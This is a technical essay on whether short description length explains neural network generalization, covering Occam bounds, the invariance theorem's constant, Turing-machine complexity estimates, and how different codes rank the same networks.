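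The bound fails if Alice chooses her code after seeing the labels. Suppose she trains the Inception network on random labels, sees which weights memorize them, and then gives those weights a one-bit codeword. With δ = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, the formula would allow a true error of 0.6%, but the actual error is about 90%. The proof breaks down at its first step because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a network picked in advance, and the network with the one-bit codeword now depends on the labels. A code fixed before Alice sees the labels would have to include a codeword for the memorizer of every possible labeling. If all 10^50,000 codewords have the same length, each takes 166 kbits, and the allowance rises to 107 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

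Philosophers who write about model selection call a similar trick the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, someone adds a class containing only one curve, which fits the data perfectly, and then no rule that trades fit against simplicity gives a reason to reject that curve. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees of learning theory are relative to choices made before sampling, so they give no support to a class invented afterwards. He also warns that these guarantees are easy to misread. A 95% guarantee describes how often the whole procedure succeeds over repeated draws of training sets, so it doesn't strictly follow that a particular network's error is within its limit with probability 95%.

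As with random seeds, Alice can pick the best code from a list she shares with Bob and tell him which one she picked. Choosing among a million codes adds only 20 bits, which makes no visible difference to the bound with 50,000 examples. But to be sure of having a code that gives random labels a short description, she would need a list so long that naming one of its codes would take about as many bits as the labels themselves. The freedom in premise 4 is therefore harmless if Alice counts the bits needed to name her code.

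### Bounds for real networks

Blier and Ollivier collected codelengths for the weights of image classifiers that other researchers had trained or compressed. The table below puts these codelengths into the formula with δ = 0.05. The last row does the same for the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues added to Qwen2.5.

| Task | What Alice sends | Bits | Training examples | Allowance above training error (percentage points) |
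|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All weights at 32 bits | 8.6 million | 60,000 | 705 |
| MNIST | Compressed weights | 400,000 | 60,000 | 152 |
| MNIST | Position in a random subspace | 9,280 | 60,000 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | All weights at 32 bits | 428 million | 50,000 | 5,447 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed weights | 14 million | 50,000 | 985 |
| CIFAR-10 | Position in a random subspace | 92,800 | 50,000 | 80 |
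| GSM8K | 13 numbers, given Qwen2.5 | 208 | 7,500 | 10 |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so an allowance of 100 points or more guarantees nothing. With 50,000 examples, the allowance reaches that level when the weights take about 144 kbits. Weights stored in the usual format, or compressed to save disk space, take far more than that.

The random-subspace rows come from networks whose training could move the weights only along a few random directions. Bob regenerates the directions from a seed, and Alice sends the network's position along each one. At 32 bits per number, the codelengths correspond to 290 directions for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network classifies 90% of the test images correctly. If its training error is also near 10%, the bound guarantees a true error of at most about 33%, compared with 90% for guessing. This guarantee is loose, but it applies to a network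 with many more weights than the 290 numbers Alice sends. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 70% of the test images correctly, and if its training error is near 30%, its bound exceeds 100%.

Specifying the settings of these codes takes few bits. If the researchers tried every number of directions up to 4,096 and kept the best, specifying their choice adds 12 bits. The choice of architecture raises the same issue, since people have used MNIST and CIFAR-10 for years to decide which designs work. Even if the whole field had picked the architecture from a million candidates by looking at these labels, specifying it would add only 20 bits.

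The 2018 and 2022 papers on compression bounds for image classifiers use the same basic method with better codes. When the 2022 paper fits its prior on part of the training set, the bound can use only the remaining examples. For example, fitting a prior on half of the CIFAR-10 training set reduces *n* to 25,000, so the final network must be close enough to the prior to make up for the lost examples.

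The GSM8K row has the smallest allowance. With 95% confidence, the fine-tuned model's error rate on new problems from the same source is at most 10 percentage points above its rate on the training problems. The guarantee fails if Qwen2.5's original training data included GSM8K's training problems, because the code would then depend on those problems.

The pretrained model has a code length of 122 billion bits, so bringing the allowance below 100 points would take more than 42 billion independent examples. Pretraining texts contain more words than that, but neighboring words are not independent, so they can't be counted as separate examples in Hoeffding's inequality.

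The newest work in this line, by Yang and colleagues, avoids encoding the weights directly. It starts from a prequential code and subtracts the final network's loss on the same labels, which leaves the code's regret. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under a distribution that the training algorithm induces, and they derive a generalization bound from this. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation with the generalization error was above 0.9. This is good evidence that the regret tracks how well networks generalize, but weaker evidence about why they do, since a quantity can track generalization without causing it.

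### Why did the code fit?

The bound answers part of the objection by showing that the critic goes too far in claiming that shortness contributes nothing. Even with an arbitrary code, we can soundly infer a low true error from a short description and a low training error, as long as nobody adjusted the code to fit the labels.

But suppose that before seeing any labels, Alice had chosen a code with the codewords exchanged, so that the MNIST network above took millions of bits. The network would make the same predictions and have the same true error, but the bound would guarantee nothing. So the short codeword cannot make the network accurate, though it gives Alice a reason to expect accuracy. Wolpert meant something close to this when he insisted that only a system's guesses matter.

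A further question is why a code that nobody fitted to the labels suited them so well. At most 2^9,280 networks can have codelengths of 9,280 bits or fewer. Even if each may mislabel 10% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, together they match fewer than one in 2^142,000 of the possible labelings. If the true labels had been as unrelated to the code as random labels are, a fit this good would have been practically impossible. The proof of the bound takes a well-fitting network with a short codeword as given and derives the consequence for new data, so it doesn't explain why such a network exists.

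One answer, which the philosopher John Norton has defended and Sterkenburg discusses, is that the code fits because of specific facts about the subject matter. According to Norton, descriptive complexity is a good guide to the truth only if people have chosen a language in which the truths are simple to state. An appeal to simplicity is then an indirect appeal to background facts, such as that small shifts of a handwritten digit rarely change which digit it is. If so, the network succeeds because of those facts, which the code merely records.

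A small example from Sterkenburg supports this view. A learner uses a straight or quadratic curve to separate two classes of points in a plane. If the learner treats all the curves alike, the allowance is proportional to the square root of 5 plus a term that depends on δ. If the learner favors straight lines in advance, the 5 becomes about 4.7 when the chosen curve is straight and about 5.7 when it is quadratic. Whether the preference helps depends on where the points lie, which the theory does not address.

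Sterkenburg denies that this makes simplicity merely a disguised assumption about the world. He argues that anyone who wants such guarantees for a very rich class of hypotheses must divide up the class beforehand and trade fit against a penalty, whether or not the truth is simple. He cites Grünwald's remark that a strategy for choosing models cannot be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid". This is a good argument for adopting some code in advance. But the MDL explanation relies on a particular code giving a short description of an image classifier's weights, and the argument gives no reason to expect that.

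The objection also has a weakness, because it requires something no theory can provide. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning algorithms do only as well as guessing when averaged over every function they might have to learn. Any successful learner must therefore have a bias that suits its problems, whether or not anyone describes that bias as a code. In their view, simplicity unavoidably depends on the representation, because what a learner can learn does too. The critic cannot fairly reject the MDL account just because it needs a match between the code and the world. But the account is incomplete until it explains why codes that people wrote down without looking at the labels give short descriptions of networks that fit those labels.

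## The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

Defenders of the MDL account can use the invariance theorem against the complaint that nothing favors one code over another. The theorem guarantees that the shortest Lisp program and the shortest Python program for any object differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however large the object is. This helps with neural networks only if that number is small compared with the codelengths and datasets in question.

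### The theorem and its proof

A machine *T* takes a string of bits as its program and either outputs an object or runs forever. Let *K*_T(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that makes *T* output *x*. The invariance theorem states that there is a machine *U* such that, for every machine *T*,

$$K_U(x) \le K_T(x) + b_T \quad\text{for all } x,$$

where *b*_T depends on *T* but not on *x*.

Bédard (2025) proves the theorem in a few lines in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* by putting an interpreter in front of the program. All machines can be listed as *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on, in a way that lets a computer work out how each machine behaves from its number. *U* splits its program into a number *i* and a remaining string *q*, then does what *T*ᵢ would do with *q*. Suppose *T* is number *i* in the list and *q* is its shortest program for *x*. Then *i* followed by *q*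 makes *U* output *x*, and this program is longer than *q* only by the bits that specify *i*. Those bits act as an interpreter because they make *U* behave like *T*, and they are the same for every *x*.

*U* also has to detect where *i* ends. In Bédard's proof, the code for *i* starts with as many 1s as *i* has binary digits, followed by a 0 and then *i* itself, so *b*_T is one more than twice the length of *i*. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) uses a run of *i* zeros in its proof and then discusses shorter codes. If *i* has 400 binary digits, the run of zeros takes more than 2³⁹⁹ bits, Bédard's method takes 801, and a method that sends the length of *i* first takes 419. So even for a fixed *T*, the constant depends on the design of *U*.

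A machine is universal if it can imitate every other machine, but not every universal machine satisfies the theorem. Bédard's counterexample is a machine *W* that accepts only programs consisting of *i* 1s, a 0 and then *q* 1s, where *q* is now a number that stands for the original string. *W* can imitate every machine, but it has only *L* valid programs of length *L*, and so only about *L*²/2 of length *L* or less. Most of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits therefore need programs of more than 2⁵⁰ bits on *W*, whereas each needs at most 100 bits plus a constant on *U*.

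*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives another counterexample, a machine that runs a program only if it is written twice in a row. This doubles every complexity, so the machine ranks all networks by complexity in the same order as the original machine. But MDL adds the bits for a network to the bits for the labels, and doubling only the network's bits can change which network has the smaller total. A network that takes 1,000 more bits than its rival but saves 1,500 bits on the labels is the better choice on the original machine. On the doubled machine it takes 2,000 more bits for the same saving, so the rival is better.

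Bédard calls a universal machine "additively optimal" if it satisfies the theorem. For two such machines, the inequality holds in both directions, so the complexities they assign never differ by more than a constant. The same proof works for machines whose valid programs form a prefix code, as the universal prior requires.

Most codes used for networks are not universal machines. A decoder for Gaussian-coded weights can output weights but can't imitate other machines. The theorem then holds in only one direction: *U* needs at most as many bits as the Gaussian code plus a constant for the decoder. Nothing limits how many more bits the Gaussian code may need than *U*, or how far two such codes may differ from each other. Doubling the width of the prior, for example, adds bits for every precisely determined weight, so no additive constant covers the difference for networks of every size. Romano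 and colleagues deliberately accepted this limitation when they designed a language too weak to imitate every machine, so that they could compute the complexities of short strings. The theorem can therefore support an explanation based on Kolmogorov complexity, but not one based on a codelength calculated with a practical code.

### When two machines must agree

Suppose that *U* and *V* are both additively optimal, that no object takes more than *a* extra bits on *V* compared with *U*, and that none takes more than *b* extra bits on *U* compared with *V*. Let network *h* take *G* more bits than network *g* on *U*. On *V*, *g* can be at most *a* bits longer than it was, and *h* at most *b* bits shorter. So

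$$K_V(h) - K_V(g) \;\ge\; \bigl(K_U(h) - b\bigr) - \bigl(K_U(g) + a\bigr) \;=\; G - (a+b).$$

If *G* is greater than *a* + *b*, *g* is also simpler on *V*. If *G* is smaller, the theorem doesn't determine which is simpler on *V*. The condition is the same for total codelengths, because the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the network doesn't depend on the machine and can be included in *G*.

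If *a* and *b* are both 500 bits, the two machines are guaranteed to give the same ordering only when the gap is more than 1,000 bits. Two of the comparisons by Abudy and colleagues have smaller gaps: 640 bits for matched parentheses and 252 bits for matched parentheses and brackets. If their codelengths were Kolmogorov complexities on one machine, another machine with constants of 500 bits could reverse both comparisons without violating the theorem.

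If the constant is 500 bits, the probabilities that two universal priors assign to the same network may differ by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

Bédard considers the constant irrelevant for long enough strings, because it becomes a negligible fraction of their complexity. But comparing two networks depends on the gap between their description lengths. If two networks each take 50 million bits on *U* but differ by only 800, another machine can reverse their order just as easily as it can for two small networks with the same gap. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations*, add that the theorem gives no information about how the difference between a string's complexities on two machines behaves as strings grow, so it may rise and fall within its limits without ever settling.

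### How large the constant is

Kolmogorov commented on the constant in 1965, in a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote. He doubted that anyone could single out one machine without "explicit arbitrariness", but supposed that "reasonable" machines would give complexities that agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. This was an expectation rather than a measurement, and it depends on which machines count as reasonable.

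Chaitin later calculated some constants exactly for a universal machine based on a small version of Lisp. According to *The Limits of Mathematics*, a program of 20 characters, or 140 bits, can read a string in which every bit appears twice and print the original, so no string *x* has a complexity above 2|*x*| + 140, where |*x*| is its length. A longer program works out the length of *x* and then reads its bits one at a time, which gives a bound of |*x*| + *K*(|*x*|) + 441. Combining a program for *x* and a program for *y* into one program for the pair adds 56 bits. These figures show that useful routines can be very short on a machine built for the purpose, though none of them is the constant between two languages.

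*Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a language that Tromp invented in 2004 to give Kolmogorov complexity a simple, concrete definition. Its programs are bit strings that encode only functions, their variables and the application of one function to another. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, demonstrates the language's simplicity with very compact interpreters. Justine (2022) reports that an interpreter written in the language itself takes 232 bits, and also offers one for ordinary 64-bit Linux computers that takes 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits. As *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* points out, the ordinary version of the language does not define a universal prefix machine, so anyone who wants a universal prior has to modify it, which may change the constants.

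Interpreters for richer languages are longer. In binary lambda calculus, an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, takes 893 bits, while LambdaLisp, which has many features of an everyday Lisp, takes 163,654 bits, more than the tens of thousands Kolmogorov mentioned. For a language in everyday use, a megabyte, or 8 million bits, is a reasonable rough estimate of the interpreter's length.

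*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) and Zenil and colleagues both say that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, and it is easy to construct a machine that makes it as large as we like. Let *U* be a universal prefix machine and *h* a network that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels. Let *V* be a machine that outputs *h* when its program is the single bit 1. Every other program for *V* must begin with a million 0s, after which *V* behaves exactly like *U*. *V* is additively optimal because it can run any program for *U* with a million extra bits. On *V*, *h* has a complexity of one bit, and every other network has a complexity of more than a million bits.

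The theorem does limit this kind of cheating. Since *K*_U(*h*) is at most *K*_V(*h*) + *b*, and *K*_V(*h*) is 1, the constant *b* must be at least *K*_U(*h*) − 1. For nearly all random labelings this is about 166 kbits or more, even if *U* is given the CIFAR-10 images, because *h* contains the labels. Any interpreter for *V* on *U* must therefore be at least about that long and, in effect, contain the memorized labels. Conversely, if a new machine has a 500-bit interpreter on *U*, that machine can't shorten the description of any network by more than 500 bits. A short interpreter is therefore evidence that nobody has hidden a large network in the new machine, although it doesn't show that *U* itself was a fair starting point.

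### How many examples make the constant harmless

In learning theory's bound on true error (the Occam bound), the allowance for overfitting grows with the square root of the codelength. If changing the reference machine lengthens the description by *c* bits, the allowance for *n* examples increases by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

To keep the increase below 0.05, or 5 percentage points, *n* must be at least *c* ln 2 / (2 × 0.05²), which is about 139 examples per bit of *c*. The table applies both formulas to the interpreters above and to a constant of the size Kolmogorov expected.

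| Constant | Bits | Largest increase at 50,000 examples (percentage points) | Examples needed to keep it below 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus in itself | 232 | 4.0 | 32,000 |
| A few hundred bits | 500 | 5.9 | 69,000 |
| Binary lambda calculus on 64-bit Linux | 3,064 | 14.6 | 425,000 |
| LambdaLisp in binary lambda calculus | 163,654 | 107 | 22.7 million |
| Interpreter of one megabyte | 8 million | 745 | 1.1 billion |

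With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a constant of a few hundred bits loosens the bound slightly, but a constant of 8 million bits makes it vacuous. 8 million bits is also 48 times the 166 kbits needed to encode the labels without any network. If we know only that the description lengths on two machines differ by at most 8 million bits, one machine could compress the labels well while the other failed to compress them at all.

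The table gives the largest possible increase, which occurs when the network's original description is negligibly short. Because of the square root, the extra bits from a change of machine matter less when the description is already long. The MNIST classifier that Alice could send in 9,280 bits had an allowance of 23.2 percentage points, and another 500 bits raise it only to 23.8. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues added to Qwen2.5 take only 208 bits, so the same 500 bits raise their allowance from 10 points to 18.

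Developers now train large language models on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. If each token counts as an example, and a wrong prediction of the next token as an error, even the megabyte interpreter adds at most 0.05 percentage points. With that many examples, the 122 billion bits of Qwen2.5's weights give an allowance of 6.5 points, and the interpreter's 8 million bits would add only about 0.0002 points to it.

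But these figures assume that tokens are independent. Neighboring tokens are not, and many web pages copy or quote other pages, so it is hard to say how many independent examples such a collection is equivalent to. If it is equivalent to one example per 9,000 tokens, *n* falls to 1.1 billion and the megabyte interpreter can again add 5 points. At one example per million tokens, it can add 53. So the constant is probably harmless at this scale if the dependence between tokens extends over a few pages at most, but not if it extends much further. A constant of 500 bits would add less than half a point even at one example per million tokens.

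### Why interpreters overstate the difference

The constants in the table are lengths of interpreters, which are only upper limits on how much the complexities assigned by two machines can differ. The first row is an extreme case because it compares binary lambda calculus with itself. The true difference is zero, but the interpreter is 232 bits long.

Any given interpreter may also be much longer than necessary. For instance, Justine's 383-byte interpreter comes from an assembly source file of about 17 kilobytes, and using the length of that file as the constant would give a figure 45 times too large.

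More important for networks, Alice doesn't have to send a whole interpreter. Suppose her shortest Python program for a network consists of 90,000 bits of data and a brief routine that turns the data into weights. If Bob has Lisp instead, she can rewrite the routine in Lisp, reproducing only the Python features it uses, and leave the data unchanged. The two programs might then differ in length by a few hundred or a few thousand bits, while a Python interpreter written in Lisp could take millions. Chaitin's constants of 140 and 441 bits make such a small difference plausible, since both come from routines that unpack data.

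This is a good reason to expect that the actual difference for a given network is far below the worst case, at least between two general-purpose languages that nobody designed with the network in mind. However, nobody can check this by calculating the two complexities. As Vitányi explains, one can approach an object's Kolmogorov complexity from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no way to decide in general whether the shortest program found so far is the shortest there is. If Alice found a Python program and a Lisp program for the same network and compared their lengths, she would learn little about the difference between the two complexities, since either program might be far from the shortest.

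Vitányi and Rudi Cilibrasi deal with this by assuming that natural data contain mainly regularities that a good compression program finds, and no complicated mathematical constructions such as the digits of π. If so, the compressed file is not much longer than the data's Kolmogorov complexity. If the assumption also held for a network's weights, a good compressor's output would be close in length to their complexity on any machine with a short decompressor for it. Zenil and colleagues, however, argue that popular compressors detect only statistical regularities, such as repetitions, and that relying on a compressor brings back the problem of the constant because there is no reason to choose one compressor over another.

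### Experiments with short strings

If the constant causes the most trouble for short descriptions, very short strings should be the hardest test. Researchers have tried to measure how much the complexities of such strings depend on the choice of machine, using Turing machines small enough to run exhaustively. At each step, such a machine writes a 0 or 1 on a tape, moves left or right and changes its internal state, according to a table with one entry for each combination of state and symbol.

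Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, estimated the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*s*) of a string *s* from how often small Turing machines output it. Their method relies on Leonid Levin's coding theorem. Let *m*(*s*) be the probability that a universal prefix machine outputs *s* when coin tosses supply its program. The theorem states that −log₂ *m*(*s*) differs from *K*(*s*) by at most a constant. Soler-Toscano and colleagues replaced *m*(*s*) with the share of halting machines that output *s* when started on a blank tape.

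For two symbols and *n* states there are (4*n* + 2)^(2*n*) machines, which is about 11 billion for four states and 26.6 trillion for five. The researchers used symmetries so that they had to run only 4/11 of the five-state machines, which still took 25 processors 18 days. A machine that is still running might halt later or never. Earlier work had proved that any four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps. No such limit had been proved for five states, so the researchers stopped those machines after 500 steps. As a check, they let 12.3 billion of them run for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500.

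The four-state machines produced 1,832 different strings and the five-state machines 99,608, including every string of up to 11 bits. The order within each length looks sensible. Among strings of seven bits, 0000000 and 1111111 were the most frequent and therefore the simplest, while 0010111 and 0001011 were among the least frequent. For the 1,832 strings that both sets of machines produced, the four-state frequencies accounted for 99.23% of the variation in the five-state frequencies, and the correlation between the strings' ranks was 0.93. Twenty strings differed by 600 places or more between the two rankings, and all of them were tied in the four-state ranking.

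This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because frequencies fall steeply with length. The string 1011, for example, was about 7,000 times as frequent as 10111011. A correlation between raw frequencies therefore depends mostly on the shortest strings, and a correlation between ranks arises partly because both lists put short strings first.

The two sets of machines also overlap, so about a fifth of the larger experiment repeats the smaller one. Soler-Toscano and colleagues call the overlap negligible, and there are only 0.04% as many four-state machines as five-state ones. But a five-state machine behaves exactly like a four-state machine if none of its first four states leads to the fifth, whatever the table entries for the fifth state are. Each entry has 22 possible values, 18 of which avoid the fifth state, so all eight entries for the first four states avoid it in (18/22)⁸, or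 20%, of five-state machines. Both experiments also use the same type of machine, so they don't show what would happen with an unrelated type.

Another comparison by the same group, *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), found that the frequency-based estimates agree with the number of instructions used by the smallest machine that produces each string. This is a better test of the method, because a string's overall frequency need not reflect the size of that machine. However, both numbers again come from the same family of machines.

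Vitányi rejects the method as a way to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. His main objection is that the experiments do not account for the coding theorem's own constant. The theorem's proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, and he estimates that specifying this machine takes much more than 100 bits. He says the complexities reported in the experiments are below 20 bits. (The rarest string in the five-state experiment would come to about 30, which does not affect his argument.) An estimate of 20 bits with a possible error of over 100 gives no information about the true value. He also points out that one of the group's later formulas weights the machines so that the total is infinite, whereas the probabilities of all strings may add up to at most 1. He concludes that the method is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove it correct.

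Vitányi's objection about the constant has the same weakness as the argument from interpreter lengths, because the constant in a proof is only an upper limit and the actual error could be much smaller. But the people who report the estimates have to show that it is, and agreement between two overlapping sets of similar machines doesn't show it. His criticism doesn't refute the agreement itself, which is still a fact about small Turing machines.

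The longest string in the five-state experiment had 49 bits, while the weights of Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network take about 53 million bits in the usual format. Zenil and colleagues extend the method to larger objects by cutting them into small blocks, finding short programs for the blocks and combining the results. They report that when this procedure loses accuracy, it performs like Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each block occurs.

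## How different codes rank the same networks

The invariance theorem does not limit how much two practical codes can disagree, so the only way to measure their disagreement is to apply them to networks. Two small invented networks show that the codes can disagree completely.

### A reversal, and a flag that repairs it

Networks A and B share an architecture with 10,000 weights and fit the training labels equally well. Every weight in A is +1 or −1, in no particular pattern. In B, 9,800 weights are zero and the other 200 are arbitrary 32-bit numbers.

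Suppose Alice uses a codebook code. She sends a table of the distinct weight values, at 32 bits each, and then a fixed-length index into the table for every weight. A has two values, so its table takes 64 bits and each index takes 1 bit, for a total of about 10,060 bits. B has 201 values, so its table takes 6,432 bits and each index takes 8 bits, for a total of about 86,400 bits. Under this code, A's description is less than one-eighth as long as B's.

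With a sparse code, Alice sends the positions of the nonzero weights and then their values. For B, specifying 200 positions out of 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits and the values take 6,400, for a total of about 7,800. None of A's weights is zero, so A takes 320,000 bits, and its message is now about 41 times as long as B's.

Engineers who compress networks use versions of both codes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the lack of a prescribed code for hypotheses a main problem with the simple two-part code. Small details of a code also affect the comparison. If Alice gives common values shorter indices, as Wiedemann and colleagues do, and uses 14 bits to record each value's frequency, B's description shrinks from 86,400 bits to about 12,200. A's barely changes, so its lead falls from 76,000 bits to about 2,100.

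Alice and Bob can avoid choosing between the two codes by putting both on a shared list, with a one-bit flag to tell Bob which one Alice used. A then takes 10,060 bits plus one and B takes 7,800 plus one. In general, with a list of *k* codes that have lengths *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ, the combined code has length

$$L(h) = \log_2 k + \min_{j} L_j(h).$$

A combined code can first identify one of *k* listed codes and then use it to describe the network. For every network, this takes at most log₂ *k* bits more than the best code on the list. Averaging the *k* corresponding priors works at least as well, because the average gives each network at least 1/*k* of the highest probability that any of those priors gives it.

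The flag lets Alice give a useful guarantee for both networks. With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the Occam bound limits overfitting to 26 percentage points for A and 77 for B under the codebook code, and to 149 for A and 23 for B under the sparse code. With the flag, the limits are 26 for A and 23 for B, so which network ranks higher hardly matters.

The choice of which codes to include in the list is still arbitrary. A third network, C, has 10,000 weights in a 100 × 100 grid, where each weight is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. C takes 320,000 bits under the sparse code and up to 460,000 under the codebook code, so it ranks last by a wide margin under the combined code. If Alice and Bob add a code that sends the 200 row and column numbers, C takes about 6,400 bits and ranks first. This adds only 0.6 bits to the descriptions of A and B, because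 the flag grows from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

Adding codes to the list only slightly lengthens the descriptions of networks it doesn't help, and it can shorten the descriptions of others by hundreds of thousands of bits. This is a good reason to use long lists. But the ranking of two networks under any particular list is provisional, because someone may later think of a code that suits the lower-ranked network better.

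### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier compared several types of code on real data in 2018. The table shows how many bits each code needs to encode the training labels, and the test accuracy of the network it used. The three rows marked "weights only" repeat the codelengths used earlier for the Occam bound. They leave out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network, because the original publications didn't always report the final training loss.

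| Code | MNIST (kbits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight (weights only) | 8,600 | 98.4% | 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network (weights only) | 400 | 98.4% | 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace (weights only) | 9.28 | 90% | 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
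| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The paper reports inconsistent results for the variational code. This section uses the figures from its text and second table, but its first table lists 22.2 kbits and 98.2% accuracy for MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy for CIFAR-10. The differences are too small to affect the comparison with the prequential code.

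The missing code lengths for the labels matter more, and they can be roughly estimated for the random subspace. The estimate assumes that the network's training accuracy equals its test accuracy, and that Alice gives the predicted class a probability equal to that accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The MNIST labels then take about 47 kbits, for a total of about 56 kbits, well below the uniform code. The CIFAR-10 labels take about 92 kbits, for a total of about 184 kbits, which is above the uniform code. Using the network's own graded probabilities would probably shorten both totals, so it is unclear whether the random subspace code compresses CIFAR-10 at all.

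On CIFAR-10, the compressed two-part code and the prequential code used networks with the same test accuracy, 93.3%. The two-part code needed at least 14,000 kbits, far more than the uncompressed labels, so by that measure its network was too complex to have compressed them. The prequential code needed 45.3 kbits, about a quarter of the labels' original length. The networks were different, but nothing suggests that the second was 300 times simpler in any sense that doesn't depend on the code.

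The network that gave the shortest total also depended on the code. Blier and Ollivier tried several architectures with the variational code and kept those with the shortest total. The main text says these were small convolutional networks modeled on LeNet, a design from the 1990s, but an appendix says that fully connected networks compressed better. In either case, the selected networks were small and not very accurate. With the prequential code, the shortest total came from the largest kind of network they tried, a VGG-style network with 13 convolutional layers. Blier and Ollivier conclude that choosing by variational codelength leads to smaller networks than choosing by accuracy on held-out data.

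Part of the loss in accuracy comes from how the variational networks were tested. Their weights were drawn at random from the distribution β, whereas other researchers use the center of β and get better results. This difference could explain a few percentage points of the loss on MNIST, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 93% to 62% on CIFAR-10.

### Why the variational code did badly

Training minimized the variational codelength directly, but the result was still twice as long as the prequential codelength on CIFAR-10 and six times as long on MNIST. An unsuitable prior could explain the gap. Gaussian priors with various variances, and a version that treats the variance as unknown, gave what Blier and Ollivier call "similar results", which counts against the prior's width as the cause. Similar results would be expected if the labels determined most weights only loosely. However, Blier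 and Ollivier give no figures for the other variances, they chose the standard deviation of 0.05 that gave the shortest code, and they tried only Gaussian priors that treat the weights as independent.

They suggest three other explanations: the optimization may not have found the best β, the bell curves may match the true posterior poorly, or the exact Bayesian codelength may itself be longer than the prequential one.

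The second of these must be at least partly right, because networks have many equally good weight settings and a bell curve covers only one group of them. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a model that has a single weight *w* and predicts sin *w*. Because the sine repeats, doubling α in a uniform prior from −α to α also doubles the number of good values of *w*, so the exact codelength stays about the same. If an approximation covers only one good value, its codelength grows by one bit with each doubling of α.

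Reordering a network's units is the simplest way to get different weights that compute the same function. The possible orderings correspond to about 1,100 bits in the LeNet-like network, which has layers of 6, 16, 120 and 84 units, and about 3,400 bits in the fully connected network with two layers of 256. The variational code on CIFAR-10 was 43,700 bits longer than the prequential code, so reorderings can't account for much of the difference. The posterior may contain many more good settings that compute different functions, but nobody has counted them.

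Shaw and colleagues prove that every two-part code has an equivalent variational code, which gives the same codelength to the same model. The proof uses a β that puts all its probability on a single hypothesis. The two types of code therefore agree if β may take any form, and Blier and Ollivier's result applies to the bell curves that people can optimize in practice, not to variational coding in general.

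### The cost of the first labels

The prequential code has its own weakness, since its total includes the confident mistakes a large network makes when trained on only a few dozen images. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier set block boundaries at 10, 20, 40 labels and so on up to 40,960. After about 1,000 labels, the VGG-style network was using fewer bits than the uniform code for new labels, but it needed about 5,000 before its total code length fell below the uniform code's. This delay is known as the catch-up phenomenon.

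To remedy this, Alice tells Bob before each block which of four agreed predictors will encode it best: the uniform code, a small convolutional network, or the VGG-style network trained with or without batch normalization and data augmentation. For the 13 blocks after the first, these choices take 26 bits to send if the four predictors are equally likely. Switching predictors cuts the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Switching between copies of a single network trained for different numbers of epochs (passes through the data) does nearly as well, at 34.9 kbits.

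Bob ends up with the same VGG-style network, with 93.3% test accuracy, whether or not Alice switched, but the codelengths differ by almost a quarter. The longer code needs extra bits because that architecture predicts badly when trained on very few images, which has little to do with how well the fully trained network generalizes.

The same thing happens with the Bayesian mixture code, which at first sight is quite different. Statisticians call the probability that it gives the training labels the marginal likelihood. By the chain rule of probability, the codelength is

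$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}),$$

with the inputs left out for brevity. The right-hand side is a prequential code that sends one label at a time and predicts each one by averaging over all weight settings, weighted by how well they explain the earlier labels. So the Bayesian code and this particular prequential code are the same code, and a prior that predicts the first few labels badly makes it longer even if the later predictions are excellent.

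In an example that Lotfi and colleagues could calculate exactly, the model with the shorter codelength predicted worse. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. One model had all nine frequencies and the other only the lowest three, and every coefficient in both had a standard Gaussian prior. The larger model fitted the true curve much better. But the logarithm of the marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the larger model and 53.8 for the smaller one, which, if these are natural logarithms, makes the smaller model's codelength about 36 bits shorter. The marginal likelihood favored the smaller model until there were 297 points, although the larger model predicted better from about 50 onward.

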